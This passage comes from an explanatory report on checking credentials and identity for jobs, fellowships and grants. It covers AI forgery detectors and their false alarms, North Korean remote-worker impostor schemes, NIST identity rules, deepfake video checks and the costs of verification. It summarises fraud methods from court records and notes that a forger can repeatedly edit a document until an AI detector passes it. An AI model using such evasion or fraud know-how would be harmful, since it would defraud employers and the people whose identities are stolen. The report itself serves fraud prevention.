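An offer letter has no hologram to check, and the smooth, digital lettering that gives away a fake card is normal in a genuine letter. The study also found mismatched fonts and malformed letters, which would be signs of forgery in an offer letter too, but *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* describes newer text editors designed to avoid those faults.

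Vinogradov also suggests that services selling false identity documents mainly use templates and ordinary editing, with AI playing a minor role. A forger can edit a real offer letter in the same way. The reassurance applies better to paper diplomas, as long as the evaluator receives the diploma itself, not a scan.

### What a flag is worth

Even a detector that rarely flags genuine documents can produce mostly false alarms if few documents are forged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 50.9 per cent of the fakes in TextFake and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of the real pictures. If it did equally well on 1,000 documents sent to a fellowship, 50 of them forged, it would catch about 25 forgeries, miss about 25 and flag about 11 genuine documents, so about 69 per cent of the flagged documents would be forged.

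If only 10 of the 1,000 documents were forged, Claude would catch about five and flag 12 genuine ones, so only 30 per cent of the flagged documents would be forged. The detector would be just as accurate as before, but there would be fewer forgeries to find. This lower base rate may be more realistic for many programmes, since the Canadian letter checks appear to have caught forgeries in at most about 1.6 per cent of letters.

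The next table adds results for GAPL and for the 20 university students who judged AI-made images in *SynCred-Bench* (2026). The students caught 60.2 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 35.8 per cent of the real images. Their pictures were different from those used to test the software, so the comparison is rough.

| Who or what checks 1,000 documents | If 50 are forged | If 10 are forged |
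|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 caught, 11 genuine flagged | 5 caught, 12 genuine flagged |
| GAPL | 38 caught, 166 genuine flagged | 8 caught, 173 genuine flagged |
| Students | 30 caught, 340 genuine flagged | 6 caught, 354 genuine flagged |

GAPL was the most accurate detector in TextFake, where half the pictures were fake. It would be a poor choice here, because it catches only a few more forgers than Claude does but flags about 14 times as many honest applicants. A fellowship comparing products should ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, and ignore any single accuracy figure.

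Using several detectors can increase false alarms. If a fellowship runs five independent checks, each with a false alarm rate of 1.2 per cent, and flags any file that fails one of them, it will flag nearly 6 per cent of genuine files. If 10 of 1,000 files are forged, it will flag about 58 honest applicants.

The example also assumes that all the forgeries are complete AI-generated pictures, which are easier for Claude to catch. If most are real PDFs with one number changed, Claude might catch one in ten of them and still flag the same number of genuine files. With 10 forgeries, the fellowship would then have one forger among 13 flagged applicants.

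### Enquire or reject?

A flag from a classifier is a good reason to contact the issuer. Suppose a fellowship receives 1,000 letters, 50 of them forged, and Claude flags 36. Calling the employers behind those 36 letters would expose about 25 forgeries, whereas calling 36 employers at random would expose about two. But rejecting everyone whose letter was flagged would punish 11 people who had done nothing wrong, based on a score they had no way to contest.

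Some findings in the file itself are much stronger. If the robotics company's PDF contains an earlier version with a salary of $62,000, anyone can open it and see the change. HR might have corrected a mistake before sending the letter, so the fellowship should still ask before it decides. It can show the applicant both versions, then ask the company which salary it offered.

A clean result is weaker evidence. In the example with 50 forgeries, it lowers the chance that a letter is forged from 5 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, and it may barely lower the chance for an edited PDF. An applicant may also have run the letter through the same detector and edited it until it passed. If the fellowship would normally call the company about a salary it plans to match, it should still call after a clean result.

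## Whether the credential belongs to the person presenting it

A true, unaltered statement can still mislead a verifier if the wrong person presents it. *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop* (Losowsky, 2026) describes how this happened to The Markup while it was hiring an engineer. Losowsky happened to know someone at a company on one applicant's résumé. The contact confirmed that the applicant had worked there and highly recommended him.

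On the video call, the applicant's answers were vague. He said he lived in Morrisville, North Carolina, and that it felt freezing there that day, although the temperature was 82°F (28°C). Losowsky later sent a screenshot of the call to the contact, who said it was "definitely not the same" person the company had hired.

Losowsky had done what advocates of issuer lookup advise. The contact worked at the real company, and the applicant had not supplied the contact's details. The answer was true, but it was about a different person.

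Advocates of lookups and signed credentials focus on false documents, so they rely on confirmation from the issuer. Security investigators worry more about who is presenting the credential. In 2024 the FBI urged companies to verify identity during hiring (Fortune, 2024). NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* recommends checking details with an authoritative source to catch falsified documents, and comparing the applicant's face with a checked document to catch someone using another person's identity.

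### The engineer called Thomas H.

The best-documented cases involve North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under other people's names to earn money for a government under sanctions. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Kejia Wang* describes one such scheme and the charges against a New Jersey man who pleaded guilty. A Justice Department indictment (2025) adds allegations about his associates, most of whom were still at large in April 2026.

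1. In May 2021 a member of the group opened an account with an online background check service. The group used it to look up more than 700 Americans and verify the personal details of people whose identities the workers intended to use.
2. The group forged driving licences and Social Security cards that combined a real person's details with a worker's photograph.
3. In December 2022 a worker applied to a California software company as "Thomas H.", a real US citizen, and sent copies of two forged cards.
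4. The company hired him in January 2023. He signed the federal form on which new employees declare their right to work, again as Thomas H.
5. He had told the company that he lived in California, but he asked it to send his laptop to Wang's home in New Jersey. An accomplice installed software that let him control it from abroad.
6. By May 2024 the company had paid about $198,850 in wages into an account that another member of the group had registered.

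The court documents do not show what checks the company ran. A background check on Thomas H. would have returned his true name, date of birth, Social Security number and any criminal record, but nothing about the person doing the work.

The group did have to invent work histories, and it created companies to support them. Wang registered Hopana Tech in New Jersey as a software business at his home address, and an associate set up its website. An employer could have found the company in the state register, called it and reached Wang. When a payments firm asked about a deposit in the name of another stolen identity, he said the person was a software engineer whom one of his companies had hired and outsourced. Impostors can also claim real people as colleagues. IT Brew's *An AI security company's tango with a deepfake applicant* (2026) reports that people regularly pose on LinkedIn as employees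 of iProov, an identity verification company, and connect with its new staff to look credible.

The scheme used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. It brought in more than $5 million and cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other losses. A judge sentenced Wang to nine years in prison.

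A separate scheme run from a house in Arizona used 68 stolen identities to reach 309 American companies, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The workers tried to get jobs at two government agencies but generally failed, though the IRS does not explain why.

Wang's group still relied on forgeries, which is a fair point in favour of document checks. An employer would have caught the impostor by comparing the photograph on the licence with the one in the state's records, but not by checking only the printed details.

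### When the real person helps

In March 2023, Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, of Maryland, joined a video interview with the chief executive of a Virginia technology company and showed his own, genuine driving licence and US passport. The company hired him, but a man in China then did the work through Vong's laptop. At least 13 companies paid Vong more than $970,000 between 2021 and 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*.

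This case supports both sides of the argument. No identity check would have stopped Vong, because he was who he said he was. But his résumé falsely claimed a bachelor's degree and 16 years of experience, and a degree lookup would probably have exposed him.

Three men prosecuted in a federal court in Georgia let overseas workers apply for jobs in their names. They helped the workers pass video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, according to the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*. Two of them took drug tests on the workers' behalf, the Justice Department reported when they pleaded guilty. One of the three, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397, but the other two earned at least $3,450 and $4,500, so some people will evidently lend their identity for very little money.

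### What an identity check can catch

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) sets rules for identity checks on people who use US government services online. The checker collects enough details to single out one person, confirms that the documents and details are genuine, and then confirms that the applicant is the documents' owner. The guidelines define three levels of assurance:

- Level 1 requires one piece of evidence. It aims to stop automated fraud and the simple misuse of stolen data.
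- Level 2 requires two pieces, or one that the issuer has digitally signed. It aims to stop basic forgery and the theft of documents.
- Level 3 requires a trained person to meet the applicant on site and record a biometric, such as a facial image or fingerprint.

A fellowship could use an identity document check to link a credential to an applicant. It would compare the name and date of birth on the document with those in the issuer's record, and the photograph on the document with the applicant's face.

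The document check is essential because the forged cards in Wang's scheme carried the workers' own photographs, so even a perfect face comparison would have matched each impostor to the card.

NIST also limits how often the automated parts of a check may fail.

| Check | Mistake | Highest rate NIST allows |
|---|---|---|
| Document scan | Accepts a forged document | 10% |
| Document scan | Rejects a genuine document | 10% |
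| Face comparison | Matches two different people | 1 in 10,000 |
| Face comparison | Fails to match a person with their own picture | 1 in 100 |
| Spoof detection | Accepts a fake face, such as a mask | Just under 7% |

These figures are upper limits, not measurements of any product, so a service could meet them and still accept one forged licence in ten. Among 1,000 honest applicants, it could wrongly reject about 100 genuine documents and fail about ten face comparisons. NIST therefore recommends offering these applicants a trained reviewer who can consider other evidence. NIST also requires services to publish their test results, so a fellowship can ask for measured rates before buying a service.

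The limit on false face matches gives less protection against someone with many identities to choose from. If an impostor had photographs of 700 people and each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of wrongly matching the impostor's face, the chance of at least one match would be about 7 per cent. Choosing people who looked like the impostor would raise it further.

For many applicants, NIST also accepts the simpler check of mailing a code to an address that an official source has confirmed. A code mailed to the real Thomas H.'s home would not have reached the impostor and might have alerted the real man. This check would not have worked against Vong, who could have read out the code.

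### Deepfakes and lent phones

A live face check can fail if software is generating the face. Fortune (2025) describes a recruiter who suspected that a candidate on a video call was using a face filter. She asked the candidate to wave a hand in front of their face, which can disrupt such filters, and the candidate immediately left the call. Leaving was suspicious, but it does not show what software the candidate was using.

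NIST requires staff who check identities by video to make requests at random, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. Unexpected requests are harder for an impostor to prepare for, though better deepfake software may handle them.

Some impostors bypass the camera and feed fake video directly into the call. NIST requires identity services to check for virtual cameras, the programs that do this, and for signs that the video has been manipulated. It warns that these measures cannot stop every attack. Its 7 per cent limit covers fake faces shown to a real camera, and it sets no equivalent limit for injected video. Services must document how often their image analysis misses the fakes they test, and give the figures to client organisations that ask. An ordinary video interview has few of these protections, so a fellowship with serious doubts should meet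 the applicant in person.

Holder binding addresses a different weakness, the use of a copied credential file. A signed identity credential also prevents the trick with the licences, because replacing the photograph would invalidate the issuer's signature. The fellowship could ask for the identity and job credentials together, check that the names and dates of birth match, and compare the signed photograph with the person on the call.

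At level 2, NIST accepts evidence from a wallet if the holder unlocks the wallet on the device, for example with a PIN. This shows that someone unlocked the wallet, but not who. The holder could lend a friend the phone and share the PIN, or approve the request for the friend.

### Repeating the check

Some candidates pay a professional to attend the interview for them, according to Fortune. An employer can catch this by comparing the person at the interview with the candidate's identity document, and then with the person who arrives on the first day. A fellowship could do the same at its opening meeting. It should get the applicant's consent before keeping a picture, and delete the picture after the last comparison.

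Sending a screenshot to a past employer, as Losowsky did, is probably the easiest way to detect a stolen identity. The FBI has also advised employers to look for phone numbers and email addresses that several applicants share, according to TechTarget.

| Remedy | Impostor with a stolen identity | Real owner takes part or lends a phone | Deepfake of the real owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot sent to a past employer | Works if someone there remembers the real person | Fails if the owner attended the call | Can fail if the fake is good |
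| Identity document checked with its issuer | Works if the check includes the photograph | Fails | Does not test the video |
| Holder binding with a signed photograph | Works if someone compares the face | Fails if the owner cooperates | Needs a live face check as well |
| Live face comparison | Fails if the forged card has the impostor's photograph | Fails if the owner attends | Catches some fakes |
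| Repeated checks | Add little if the same impostor always attends | Catch a change of person, but not an owner who keeps attending | Give more chances to notice |

Vong could have passed every identity check in the table by turning up, so the company had to find out whether he could do the job to catch him.

### Testing the work instead

The best argument for relying less on credentials is that employers mostly use them to predict how well someone will work. An applicant can forge a letter from a robotics company in minutes, but the letter will not help them fix a fault in a robot's software while an interviewer watches. A supervised test would probably have exposed Vong, who had no experience as a software developer. Supervised tests also give a fair chance to good applicants who lack impressive credentials or whose former employers do not answer enquiries.

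In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-estimated how well different hiring methods predict job performance. Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* compares their results with the standard estimates from 1998. Each estimate is a correlation between applicants' scores and their job performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

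| Method | 1998 estimate | Sackett and colleagues | Standard deviation across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers the same way. In a work sample, the applicant does part of the job.

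The estimates fell because researchers had been overcorrecting for a real problem. Employers can measure performance only among people they hired, whose test scores may vary less than those of all applicants, which can make the correlation between scores and performance look weaker. Suppose the correlation among employees is 0.30 and researchers assume that applicants' scores are spread 1.5 times as widely. The usual formula raises the estimate to 0.43. But if employees' scores actually vary as much as applicants' scores, the correct figure is still 0.30.

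Even around the revised averages, validity varies widely between settings. If it follows a bell curve, the middle 80 per cent of structured interviews would have validities from about 0.18 to 0.66, and work samples from about 0.21 to 0.45. A follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, urges employers to consider this variation as well as the average. A reply, *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* (2023), objects that interviews and work samples are only methods, and can measure almost any skill. A fellowship should therefore choose tasks that resemble its own work, and not expect an interview to work well just because it is structured.

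These tests also leave most of the variation in performance unexplained, since a correlation of 0.33 means that work sample scores account for about 11 per cent of it. The estimates predate current AI models, which can complete many take-home tasks for an applicant. Fabric, which analyses AI-run interviews, flagged 38.5 per cent of candidates in 19,368 interviews for cheating, according to The Interview Guys' *The State of Hiring Fraud 2026* (2026). A flag does not prove cheating, but trusting an unsupervised test would be unwise. An interviewer can ask the applicant to explain their work and then to change it on the spot. If fellows will use AI in their work, the test can allow it too.

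Tests also put a burden on applicants. If 200 people each spend four hours on an unpaid task, they give up 800 hours, and most get nothing in return. A two-hour test given only to 20 finalists would take 40 hours, and the fellowship could afford to pay for them. A trial period is a greater burden, because an applicant may have to leave a job before knowing whether the new one will last. Scammers also use tests. Losowsky reports that someone sent jobseekers fake technical tests with The Markup's logo, followed by a false contract and a request for financial information.

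A skilled impostor can pass a work test without cheating. The Justice Department describes the North Korean workers as highly skilled, and the California company employed the impostor posing as Thomas H. for more than 15 months. A trial period can also give an impostor time to do harm. In another of Wang's cases, a defence contractor hired a worker in January 2024, and someone used the worker's laptop to download export-controlled files between 19 January and 2 April. A three-month trial would have ended about a week after the last download.

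A test also can't establish facts that matter for legal or financial reasons. Vong's job required US citizenship, a nurse needs a licence, and a grant might be open only to people who finished a doctorate within the past five years. In the running example, a test might show the fellowship that the applicant is an excellent engineer, but not whether the robotics company pays $62,000 or $82,000.

### Do forged documents or impostors cost more?

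Hiring even one impostor can be expensive. The company that employed the false Thomas H. lost about $282,300 in legal fees, network repairs and other losses, on top of his wages, according to the Justice Department. Daily Security Review's *Two Americans Jailed for Running North Korean IT Worker Laptop Farms* (2026) reports that two other Americans who hosted laptops for such workers brought in $1.2 million in wages but caused more than $1.5 million in clean-up costs. The people whose names the workers use can also suffer. Prosecutors in the Arizona case alleged that the scheme created false tax liabilities for more than 35 people, according to Good Morning America.

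These cases do not show that impostors cause more loss overall than forged credentials do. The Justice Department has prioritized laptop hosts since March 2024, so it is more likely to find and count their crimes than a forged transcript in a fellowship application. Many cases also involve both an impostor and a false credential, such as Vong's false degree.

Whether forged degrees or impostors are the bigger problem depends on how common each is and how much each case costs. Suppose that of every 1,000 remote employees, 20 used a forged degree, at an average cost of $5,000 each, and one was an impostor who cost as much to clean up after as the false Thomas H., about $282,000. The forgeries would cost $100,000 in total, less than the one impostor. If only one employee in 5,000 were an impostor, impostors would cost an average of about $56,000 per 1,000 employees, and forgery would be the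 bigger problem.

To measure the real rates, researchers could take a random sample of recent hires, confirm each credential with its issuer, and separately check each person's face against a photograph from an official record. They would then track the costs for a year or two, subtracting the value of any work the employer received. They should do the same for fellowships, where an impostor might take the grant but never use a company network. The sample would have to be large, because even if researchers found no impostors among 3,000 people, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

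## How much to check in hiring, fellowships and grant programmes

Every check takes money or staff time, or intrudes on the applicant's privacy, so a verifier has to decide whose claims to check and when. Some people want to check everyone at the start. In response to the copied transcripts in Missouri, Renta recommended verifying identity early in the application. National Law Review's *Your Next Data Breach May Start With a Job Interview* (2026) suggests that employers authenticate documents when people apply, test for a live face at the interview and verify again at the offer stage.

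Others check only the people they select. Business schools typically wait until they have admitted someone, according to the admissions site Clear Admit, to avoid paying for checks on applicants they will reject. Poets&Quants' *Schools doing background checks on admits* (2013) reported that Cornell's business school started its checks once a candidate had paid a deposit, and that it had withdrawn no offers as a result in the previous year. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also prefers late checks, but for privacy reasons. Its draft guidance, *Verifying candidates*, tells employers to verify only successful candidates where possible, and to be ready to justify any earlier check.

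### When a check pays

A check is worth making when:

chance of forgery × chance of catching it × loss avoided > price of the check + expected harm from false alarms

Suppose a fellowship has 2,000 applicants, 40 finalists and 20 awards of $60,000. A lookup costs $30 and catches 90 per cent of forged credentials. Two of the finalists rely on forged credentials, and one of them would win an award, which would be a complete loss.

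Checking the 40 finalists costs $1,200 and saves $54,000 on average, which is 90 per cent of one award. Checking all 2,000 applicants costs $60,000 and saves the same $54,000, because any forgers among the other 1,960 would not have received an award anyway. The average saving per check falls from $1,350 to $27, slightly less than the $30 each check costs.

These figures leave out false alarms. If the lookup also fails to confirm the credentials of 8 per cent of honest people, as in the earlier example of invented degrees, it would flag about three of the 38 honest finalists. If the fellowship rejected everyone it could not confirm, it would turn away those three to stop two forgers. If staff instead spent two hours on each of the three cases, at $50 an hour, the false alarms would cost $300 and the check would still be well worth the money. Checking all 2,000 applicants would produce about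 160 false alarms and 320 hours of work, which a small fellowship could not manage.

### Honest applicants who miss the final

The best argument for checking early is that each forger in the final has taken a place from an honest applicant. Catching the forger later protects the $60,000 but doesn't help that applicant, who has already been rejected.

Checking everyone at the start would restore, on average, 1.8 of the two lost places in the final. It would cost $58,800 more than checking only the finalists, or about $32,700 per restored place. An average finalist has an even chance of winning $60,000, so a place in the final is worth about $30,000. The people who just missed the final were probably weaker than the average finalist, so a place would have been worth less to them. On these numbers, checking everyone is not quite worthwhile, but it could be if lookups were cheaper.

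The fellowship could spend much less by choosing 40 provisional finalists, checking them before inviting anyone, and offering any place that opens up to the next person in the ranking. Replacing both forgers would take two more lookups and cost $60. The fellowship would need a reserve list and enough time, since some registrars take weeks to reply.

This remedy doesn't help people whom a forger displaced in an earlier round. If readers first cut the 2,000 applicants to 200, a forger who made the 200 but not the final could still have displaced someone who would have reached the final. Checking all 200 would cost $6,000, which might be worthwhile if the fellowship had reason to expect many forgeries.

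Early checks might also deter lying. The University of California checks some claims from about 1 per cent of its applicants at random, and Inside Higher Ed reports that officials believe the possibility of a check is enough to keep false claims to a minimum. But if a fellowship announces that it checks every finalist, checking the other applicants too would add little deterrence, because forgers gain only if they win and already have to expect a check before that happens.

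Early checks make more sense when they cost almost nothing. In Missouri, Kidd searched the application data and found several applicants with the same phone number. Some had also logged in from places too far apart to travel between in the time between logins. Software there now screens every application, and only flagged applicants have to verify their identity in person. The university withdraws the applications of those who don't. Renta reports fewer fraudulent transcripts as a result but gives no figures. Some applicants who never came may have been honest but lived too far away.

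### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out false alarms and displaced applicants.

| Change to the example | Expected saving | Net result of checking 40 finalists | Net result of checking all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $54,000 | $52,800 | −$6,000 |
| A lookup costs $5 | $54,000 | $53,800 | $44,000 |
| A forger would win only one year in ten | $5,400 | $4,200 | −$54,600 |
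| The check catches 10% of forgeries | $6,000 | $4,800 | −$54,000 |
| Five forgers would win | $270,000 | $268,800 | $210,000 |
| Each award is $1,000 | $900 | −$300 | −$59,100 |

Checking only the finalists does better than checking everyone in every row, because it costs less and saves at least as much award money. This holds even when more fraud or cheaper lookups make checking everyone affordable. For the $1,000 awards, the fellowship could check only the 20 winners, which would cost $600 and still save $900.

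The chance of forgery is the hardest number to estimate, partly because studies count different things. Hospitals that train new doctors have studied their applicants for decades. *Identifying inaccuracies on emergency medicine residency applications* cites earlier studies in which 10 to 30 per cent of applications contained errors. *Low Misrepresentation Rates of Scholarly Work* (Alwani, Sandelski and colleagues, 2020) found little misrepresentation of research in 321 applications to one surgical programme.

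A claim that nobody can confirm may still be true. *The Outcomes of “Submitted” Publications From Applicants to Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Programs* reports that 34.5 per cent of 1,636 papers listed as "submitted" were unverifiable. Some applicants may have invented papers, but others may have submitted real ones that journals rejected. A fellowship that treated this figure as its rate of forgery would greatly overestimate the value of checking.

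### Hiring

An employer should check the claims that the job depends on, usually any required licence or degree and the past jobs that persuaded it to choose the candidate. It can do this after choosing the candidate and make the offer conditional on the result, but it should tell the candidate not to resign from their current job until the checks are complete. Many licensing boards have free public registers, so an employer can check a nurse's licence in minutes and should always do so before the first shift.

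An impostor can do damage on the first day. *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates* (Lundin, 2026) reports that the FBI has advised companies not to give new employees access to their systems until background checks are complete. An employee who has to start sooner can begin with training that doesn't require customer data or source code.

US law changes the procedure when an employer buys a report from a background screening company instead of calling past employers itself. The EEOC and FTC, the federal agencies that enforce the laws on employment discrimination and background reports, explain what the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires:

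1. The employer tells the candidate in writing, in a separate document, that it may use a report in its decision.
2. It gets the candidate's written permission and certifies to the screening company that it has followed the rules.
3. Before rejecting the candidate because of the report, it gives them a copy and a summary of their rights.
4. After rejecting them, it names the company that sold the report and explains that they can dispute it and get another free copy within 60 days.

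The third step is the most useful to honest candidates because it lets them correct a mistake before someone else gets the job. An employer that makes its own calls should also give candidates this chance. The ICO's draft guidance on wider enquiries, *Pre-employment vetting of candidates*, tells employers to let candidates explain any discrepancy, not to assume they are lying, and to keep a record of the decision. A week should be enough for a candidate to explain a wrong job title, but getting a foreign transcript may take a month or more.

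If a past employer doesn't answer, the hiring organisation can check a payroll report or contact a former manager using details it has found independently. If it still can't confirm the job, it could give the candidate a supervised test of the skills the job should have shown. If the law requires a licence, the candidate has to wait until the licensing board confirms it.

Discrimination law limits whom an employer can single out for checks. The EEOC and FTC tell employers to apply the same standards to everyone regardless of race, national origin and other protected characteristics, so checking only candidates with foreign-sounding names would be illegal. Even a uniform rule, such as rejecting everyone whose degree the employer could not confirm in 48 hours, would mostly exclude people who studied abroad, and the employer might have to show that the rule was necessary for the job. Federal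 agencies have given cases about uniform rules low priority since an executive order in April 2025, but the order did not repeal the statute.

The National Law Review article warns that a company could face a negligent hiring claim if it hires an impostor, or a discrimination claim if it buys face-checking software that wrongly flags people from some groups more often. It advises employers to test such tools for bias before using them and to record the results. In Britain, the ICO expects employers that use automated decisions in recruitment to explain how candidates can challenge a decision and ask for a human review, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

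### Rival offers in pay negotiations

In January 2015 Brian McNaughton, a chemistry professor at Colorado State University, gave his employer a forged letter offering him a job at the University of Minnesota. Colorado State gave him a $5,000 raise, according to MPR News' *Professor faked job offer from U of M to get a raise* (2018). In June 2017 the dean whose name was on the letter told Colorado State that he had never written it, and McNaughton confessed the next month, according to Chemistry World's *Disgraced US chemistry professor will not face jail time*. He resigned, was charged with a felony and reached a plea deal.

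If he received the raise throughout those 29 months, it cost the university about $12,000. If one such letter in 100 is forged, and asking the supposed author catches 90 per cent of forgeries, each check would save $108 on average, so it would be worth half an hour of someone's time.

When an applicant presents a competing job offer, the checker should ask the employer named in it whether the offer letter is genuine. An employer that won't confirm its terms to a rival still has good reason to disown a forgery in its name. The checker needs the applicant's permission first, because the call could lead the employer to withdraw a real offer.

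Some companies ask the applicant for proof of a competing offer instead. Google's recruiters now require a letter or screenshot before discussing higher pay, according to International Business Times UK's *Applicant 'Lied About Competing Offer To Get A Higher Salary'*, which cites company emails obtained by The Information. Although both are easy to forge, asking for them may deter candidates who would exaggerate in conversation but not fabricate a document.

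An employer can avoid most of the problem of forged rival offers by first deciding how much it would pay the applicant without one. If the rival offer is below that figure, the employer doesn't need to check it. If matching the offer would cost more, the employer can ask the applicant to have the rival's recruiter send it directly, or to supply the original email with its digital signature intact.

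If neither is possible, the employer can keep to its own figure without accusing anyone of lying. It could also match the offer after the applicant signs a statement that the letter is genuine. The statement would make the raise easier to reverse if the letter turned out to be forged, though it would not help detect the forgery.

### Fellowships

A fellowship often has only two or three staff, so it should check few claims and plan the work before applications open.

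1. Choose the claims that decide eligibility or payment. In the running example, these are the applicant's current job and the salary that the fellowship will match. It doesn't need to confirm a summer internship from 2017.
2. Tell applicants on the form what it will check, how and when. Ask for any former names and whether their employer knows about the application.
3. Ask only provisional finalists for documents and permission to contact issuers. Begin with the issuers that take longest to reply.
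4. Send a code to the applicant's work address just before the first payment, in case they have left the job since the final.
5. If an issuer hasn't replied by the deadline, make the award conditional and hold the payment while staff try another route.
6. Show the applicant any conflicting evidence, give them at least two weeks to reply, and let someone who did not make the first decision hear an appeal.

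Another part of the ICO's draft guidance, *Data protection and recruitment*, supports the third step. The ICO considers it unfair to ask every candidate for a degree certificate if the employer needs only the successful candidate's.

Staff should choose the verification method according to who issued the credential, not the applicant's nationality. A Canadian with a degree from a university in Beijing needs a report from CHSI, the Chinese database. Staff can check a degree from an Ohio university through the National Student Clearinghouse, even if the applicant is a Chinese citizen.

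Some applicants have not told their employer that they may leave. NYU Stern's *Details about Verification Process* tells incoming business students in this position to contact the school's verification firm. A fellowship could rely on a payroll report or an original email at first, then call the employer once the applicant has accepted the award and given notice.

NYU Stern charges incoming students $45 for verification, and Tuck School of Business' *Enrolling at Tuck* lists a fee of about $150. A fellowship should pay for the checks itself, because finalists may not be selected and checking all 40 would cost only $1,200.

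Privacy law can explain why a university won't confirm a degree. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) protects student records, but schools may release certain basic facts, such as whether someone earned a degree, without the student's consent. The U.S. Department of Education's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008) explains that schools don't have to release these facts, and that a student who opts out of their release remains opted out after leaving. A refusal might therefore result from an opt-out the applicant chose years ago as a student.

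The applicant can usually solve this by giving the school written consent. If the fellowship wants the school to find the record by Social Security number, the consent has to cover that too. The same rules also let a university that runs a fellowship return a suspect transcript to the school named on it, without the student's consent.

The EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require an organisation to have a legal basis for handling an applicant's information. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) considers consent unsuitable at most stages of recruitment, because applicants may feel they cannot refuse. It suggests that employers usually rely on their legitimate interest in verifying candidates. The fellowship may still need a signed consent form to persuade a university to answer its enquiry, but it should not use that form as its legal basis for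 the check.

The GDPR also requires organisations to be open with applicants about information they get from other sources. In a German case described in GÖRG's *Background checks during the application process* (2025), a university searched online for a job applicant whose name an interviewer had recognised, and found that he was facing criminal proceedings for fraud. The Federal Labour Court upheld a ruling that the search was lawful, but the university had to pay the applicant €1,000 because it used what it had found without telling him. If a fellowship finds that a company's website lists a different job title from the one an applicant gave, it should therefore tell the applicant before relying on it.

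The US rules on background reports can also apply outside hiring. Under the U.S. Code, "any person" who takes adverse action against a consumer because of such a report must notify the consumer. A fellowship programme that buys these reports should therefore give the same notices as an employer, or get legal advice before deciding it is exempt.

### Grants

A grant programme usually pays a university or charity to employ the researcher. Programme staff need to know whether this host is a genuine organisation, whether the applicant works there, and whether it has agreed to manage the money.

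The host can answer the first two questions by signing the application. The programme should find the research office's address independently and confirm that the signatory has authority to sign on the host's behalf. The office may not have checked the applicant's CV, so if the grant is open only to people with a recent doctorate, the programme still has to look up the degree.

It makes sense to check the host when drawing up the shortlist, since one check can cover several applicants. Staff can look for its legal registration, published accounts and earlier funders. They should also confirm that the bank account is in the host's name, and check again if anyone asks to change the account.

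A new organisation may have no accounts or earlier funders and still be legitimate. But if the applicant founded it and signs on its behalf, the signature is no more evidence than the applicant's own word. The programme could ask for a second signature from an independent board member, or pay through an established charity that agrees to manage the grant.

Paying a grant in stages limits the loss if the checks miss something. Suppose a programme pays a $200,000 grant in four equal parts and asks the research office to confirm the researcher's post before each one. If it discovers a false affiliation before the second payment, it loses $50,000 instead of $200,000. Under the cost rule, the programme can also spend less on checking at the start, because a further check would prevent a smaller loss. A small host may struggle to pay salaries while it waits for each instalment, so the first should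 cover several months.

If the research office doesn't reply, the programme should hold the money and contact the department or finance office. The applicant can ask colleagues to prompt a reply. Researchers change posts and central records can be out of date, so if the host denies the affiliation, the programme should show the applicant the denial and allow time to respond before cancelling the award.

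Programmes that fund students can also ask an applicant's school for the information they need to decide whether the applicant is eligible. According to AACRAO's *Ask the FERPA Professors* (2026), FERPA appears to let the school give a scholarship donor this information without the student's consent. It is still sensible to ask for consent, since the school doesn't have to answer.

### People whose records are hard to confirm

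A refugee may have left home without any documents. Contacting their university could also reveal their whereabouts to the government they fled, so a fellowship programme should never do this without asking them first. Graduates of a closed school may be unable to find out who holds its records, and people from countries without a central degree database may wait months for a registrar to reply.

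A rule that treats all applicants alike can hurt these groups most. Suppose 10 of the 40 finalists come from countries without databases, and the first lookup fails for 40 per cent of them but only 5 per cent of the rest. If all the finalists are honest, a fellowship that rejected everyone it could not confirm would wrongly reject four of the 10 and one or two of the other 30. Nearly three-quarters of those wrongly rejected would come from countries without databases, although only a quarter of the finalists do.

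The study of orthopaedic applicants found a gap of this kind. Among those who listed "submitted" papers, graduates of foreign medical schools averaged 2.3 unverifiable ones, compared with 0.9 for American graduates. But only six of the 594 were foreign graduates, so the finding is weak.

The fairest policy is to hold everyone to the same standard of proof but accept different kinds of evidence. Evidence of a degree could be a thesis in a library catalogue, confirmation from a former teacher whom staff found independently, or an hour's interview with a specialist in the subject. Refugees in Europe may have a European Qualifications Passport for Refugees, which is issued after trained evaluators examine any surviving documents and interview the person. Staff can confirm the passport with the body that issued it.

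Forgers can exploit this flexibility by claiming that their school has closed. The fellowship should confirm the closure and ask for evidence that is hard to invent. A 2020 audit of admissions at the University of California, described below, recommended asking applicants who could not document one claim to document another or provide statements from third parties.

If the evidence is still incomplete, the fellowship has to decide how much the claim matters. It could reasonably give a refugee an award based on a supervised test if the degree is only a sign of ability. It could not do so if the funder's rules require the degree, and it should tell applicants about that requirement before they apply, so that nobody wastes weeks searching for a record that does not exist.

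### What audits could settle

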